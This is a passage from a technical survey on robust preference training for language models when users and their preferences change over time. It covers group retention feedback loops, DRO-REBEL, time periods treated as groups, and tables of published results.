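Here $R_k$ is the group's average loss, $b_k$ is the number of newcomers in each round, and the retention function $\nu$ gives the share of users who stay, which falls as their loss rises. Training on the average loss across all users favours the larger group. The smaller group then gets worse results, loses more users and has even less influence on the next model.

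This can happen even when the groups start out equal. In one of their examples, the model predicts a single number, the right answer is $1$ for one group and $-1$ for the other, and the loss is the squared error. With equal groups, predicting 0 gives the lowest average loss. Both groups then have a loss of 1, and with $\nu = e^{-R}$ both keep 37% of their users. If one group becomes slightly larger by chance, the prediction moves towards that group's answer. While the groups are still nearly equal, the difference in size grows by about 10% in each round (a factor of $3/e \approx 1.10$). Eventually the model predicts almost exactly the larger group's answer, and the smaller group keeps only about 2% of its users from round to round. A model that minimised the higher of the two groups' losses would keep predicting 0, and the difference in size would shrink by 63% in each round.

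#### Protecting groups without labels

The developer in this model has no group labels, so Hashimoto and colleagues use a chi-squared set over individual examples. A group that supplies a share $\alpha$ of the data is a reweighting of the whole dataset, at a distance of at most $1/\alpha - 1$. If the set contains that reweighting, the robust loss is at least as high as the group's loss, so reducing the robust loss lowers the upper bound on the group's loss. A radius of 4 is enough for a group with 20% of the data, but Hashimoto and colleagues use $(1/\alpha-1)^2$, which gives 16.

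These radii are far larger than those used in preference-training experiments. At a chi-squared radius of 0.4, which performed well in Mandal and colleagues' reward-model tests, the argument covers only groups that supply at least about 71% of the data.

The protection carries over from round to round if every group's loss stays low enough. Suppose no group keeps more than 90% of its users, and one group makes up 30% of newcomers and at least 20% of current users. In Hashimoto and colleagues' model, that group's share then stays above 20% as long as it keeps at least 85% of its users, so the same radius still covers it in the next round. They acknowledge that this condition is hard to verify in practice.

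#### The simulation and the autocomplete study

In a simulation, two equal groups each gained 1,000 users per round and kept a share of their users equal to the classifier's accuracy on that group. With ordinary training, accuracy on one group usually fell rapidly after about 300 rounds, while robust training kept it at about 80%. Even when a group made up 1% of the data, robust training kept accuracy on it at 75%.

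Hashimoto and colleagues also tested text autocomplete on tweets in African-American English and Standard American English. They trained ordinary and robust models on five mixtures of the two, from 10% to 90% African-American English. Each crowd worker then retyped ten tweets in one of the two varieties using one of the ten models, rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5, and said whether they would keep using the system. The researchers used the 1,000 responses to estimate how retention depended on the mixture, and simulated repeated retraining from those estimates.

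For the minority variety, robust training raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 and retention from 0.70 to 0.85, while the majority did slightly worse. Because retention compounds over rounds, this increase would double a group's eventual size if rates stayed constant. The size settles at $b_k/(1-\nu)$, which is 3.3 times the number of newcomers per round at a retention of 0.70 and 6.7 times at 0.85.

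Nobody in the study left or stayed, and the workers were assigned a variety of English whether or not they spoke it. The models predicted each word from only the one before it. The study supports the mechanism but does not show how large the effect would be for a chat assistant. For the delivery drivers in the earlier example, a robust objective could help only while some of them were still supplying comparisons.

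### Recentring on the policy's latest responses

Sahu and Wells combine robust training with repeated updates for language models. They build on REBEL, a method whose name stands for regression to relative reward. In each round, the current policy $\pi_t$ writes two responses to each prompt and a reward model scores them. REBEL then fits the next policy by minimising

$$\left(\frac1\eta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_t(y_1\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_t(y_2\mid x)}\right]-\big[r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big]\right)^2.$$

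The loss is zero when the change in the two responses' log-probability gap equals $\eta$ times their reward gap. If the first response has a reward one point higher and $\eta = 0.5$, its odds relative to the second should rise by a factor of $e^{0.5} \approx 1.65$. Two equally likely responses would then move to 62% and 38%.

The robust version, DRO-REBEL, replaces the average of these losses with the worst case over a Wasserstein, KL or chi-squared set. The set is centred on the current round's batch, so it moves with the policy and follows response shift. But the prompts come from a fixed distribution, and the algorithm takes the reward function as given. To follow changes in users as well, a developer would have to draw each round's prompts from recent logs and retrain the reward model on new judgements.

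At the start of a round, the policy has not yet moved, so each pair's loss is its squared reward gap. The worst case therefore initially consists of the pairs with the widest gaps, and the KL and chi-squared versions give these the most weight. These pairs may be the clearest comparisons, or the ones where the reward model is most wrong.

Xu and colleagues had left open whether robust preference training must learn more slowly than ordinary training. Sahu and Wells prove that it need not for the Wasserstein and KL versions of their method. In these versions, halving the bound on the parameter error takes four times as many samples rather than sixteen times as many. The proof assumes that the policy's response pairs stay varied in every round. The bound weakens if the responses become alike, which Wolf and colleagues suspected had happened in their repeated rounds.

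#### Results under fixed shifts

Sahu and Wells repeated Xu and colleagues' emotion experiment. Ordinary REBEL, like DPO, got steadily worse as the test preferences moved away from the training mixture, while the chi-squared version was the most stable. The robust versions of REBEL also did better than robust DPO on ArmoRM scores left out of training.

The third test used HelpSteer2 prompts with ArmoRM scores for training and Anthropic's human comparisons for testing. The table shows how often the trained policy favoured the response humans chose more strongly than the reference model did.

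| Method | Llama 1B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 72.1% | 72.9% |
| Wasserstein DPO | 73.5% | 74.2% |
| KL DPO | 74.1% | 75.4% |
| REBEL | 73.8% | 75.0% |
| Wasserstein REBEL | 76.1% | 76.9% |
| KL REBEL | 76.4% | 77.3% |
| Chi-squared REBEL | 77.3% | 78.0% |

Adding the chi-squared set to REBEL improved its results by 3.5 and 3.0 points at the two sizes. Each result has a reported uncertainty of 1.1 to 1.6 points, so either gain alone could partly be chance, but all three robust versions beat ordinary REBEL at both sizes. The experiment built only one pair for each prompt, so it gives little information about recentring over many rounds. In all three tests, the distribution shifted between training and testing but stayed the same from round to round.

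### Time periods as groups

A developer can also build the ambiguity set from time periods. With $P_t$ for the comparisons from period $t$ and $\alpha_t$ for that period's normal share of the training weight, the objective is

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\omega:\;\frac12\sum_t|\omega_t-\alpha_t|\,\le\,\rho}\;\sum_t \omega_t\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim P_t}\big[\ell_\theta(z)\big].$$

This uses the group part of Jian and Yang's method, but the groups are time periods rather than clusters of texts. Rater cohorts, such as everyone recruited in the same month, could also be groups.

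Replay normally gives old data a fixed share of each batch, but here the share depends on the loss. If training on new comparisons makes the model worse on those from last spring, the worst-case objective gives last spring's comparisons more weight until their loss falls again. With four equal quarters and a radius of 0.1, the quarter with the highest loss gets 35% of the weight, and it loses the extra 10 percentage points if its loss later drops below the others.

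The choice of $\alpha_t$ matters when preferences have changed. In the earlier example, 90% of raters preferred the thorough reply in three quarters and only 10% did in the fourth. With equal shares and a radius of 0.1, the robust fit gives the thorough reply 62%, and a larger radius can lower this only to 50%. If the developer instead gives the latest quarter a share of 70% and each earlier one 10%, the fit at the same radius is 42%. The model then follows the new preference, but less strongly than it would without the robust objective, which would give 34%.

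A period with bad labels gets the same protection, so a quarter in which raters chose at random can keep extra weight indefinitely, just as a group of such raters can. Hashimoto and colleagues describe the same difficulty with noisy or malicious data, which can look like a poorly served minority.

A possible remedy is to subtract from each period's loss the lowest held-out loss that a model trained only on that period can reach. The random quarter would then have an excess loss of about zero and receive no extra weight. A quarter in which raters consistently favoured flattery would still receive extra weight, because a model can learn that preference well. Developers would need users' judgements on anchor items to find and remove such a quarter.

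#### Published tests

No published preference-training experiment appears to use time periods as groups, but *Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) tested the idea on other data. Models were trained on data from before a cut-off date and tested on later data. The group-robust method treated overlapping windows of time as groups, while fine-tuning went through the periods in order. The table shows average accuracy after the cut-off, except for hospital deaths, where it shows the area under the ROC curve.

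| Task | Ordinary training | Fine-tuning in time order | Time windows as groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender in yearbook photos | 79.5% | 82.0% | 77.1% |
| Land use in satellite images | 54.1% | 44.3% | 43.9% |
| Hospital readmission | 61.3% | 62.2% | 56.1% |
| Hospital deaths | 72.9% | 63.4% | 76.9% |
| News topics | 70.4% | 69.6% | 69.5% |
| Subjects of research papers | 45.9% | 50.3% | 39.1% |

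The group-robust method beat the other two only on predicting hospital deaths, where ordinary training's score had a standard deviation of nine points over three runs. The results were probably poor because later data are not a mixture of data from earlier periods. Protecting performance on the hardest past period prepares a model for similar data to return, but yearbook fashions from the 1930s did not return after 1970. The method may therefore be better at preserving old behaviour than at preparing a model for new users, but these tests did not measure that.

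Two related methods adapt replay in other ways. *Improving Task-free Continual Learning by Distributionally Robust Memory Evolution* (2022) applies a KL set to the stored examples and gradually makes them harder to memorise, so that a small memory can represent more of the old data. *Replay on Demand* (2026), a method for continued pretraining, needs no preset replay ratio. When a model learned legal text equally well with either Replay on Demand or a fixed 10% replay, its loss on old data rose by 0.071 and 0.125 respectively, and its scores on old tasks fell by 4.9 and 6.7 points. The advantage on task scores was smaller for a Qwen model, apparently because the replay loss tracked its abilities less closely.

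### Comparing the approaches

No published experiment appears to compare fixed robust training, plain updating and their combination on human preferences that change over time. Sahu and Wells come closest for preference training, comparing robust DPO, ordinary REBEL and robust REBEL in the same test. Yao and colleagues use data that change over time, but their tasks have fixed correct answers.

Combining a robust objective with repeated updates still leaves some of the failures of plain updating. Retraining can still reinforce a reward model's errors, which Gauthier and colleagues call alignment collapse, because a robust objective can only give more weight to comparisons already in the data. The entries for the combination in the table below are therefore partly inferred from the separate methods.

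| | Fixed robust training | Plain updating | Robust objective with updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift covered | Changes within the radius, mainly in how common known kinds of comparison are | Changes that appear in the new prompts, responses and judgements, after a delay | Both, with the radius covering the time between updates |
| Data needed | One set of comparisons and an estimate of the total shift | New comparisons in every round | New comparisons in every round, an estimate of the shift per round, and dates or cohort labels if these define the groups |
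| Typical failure | Users move outside the set, or mislabelled comparisons gain weight | The model learns rater drift, forgets earlier behaviour and loses poorly served users | The model still learns rater drift, and a badly labelled period can keep extra weight |
| Cost | Lower accuracy if the radius is too large | Labelling, retraining and testing in every round | The costs of updating plus tuning the radius, which can be smaller when updates are frequent |
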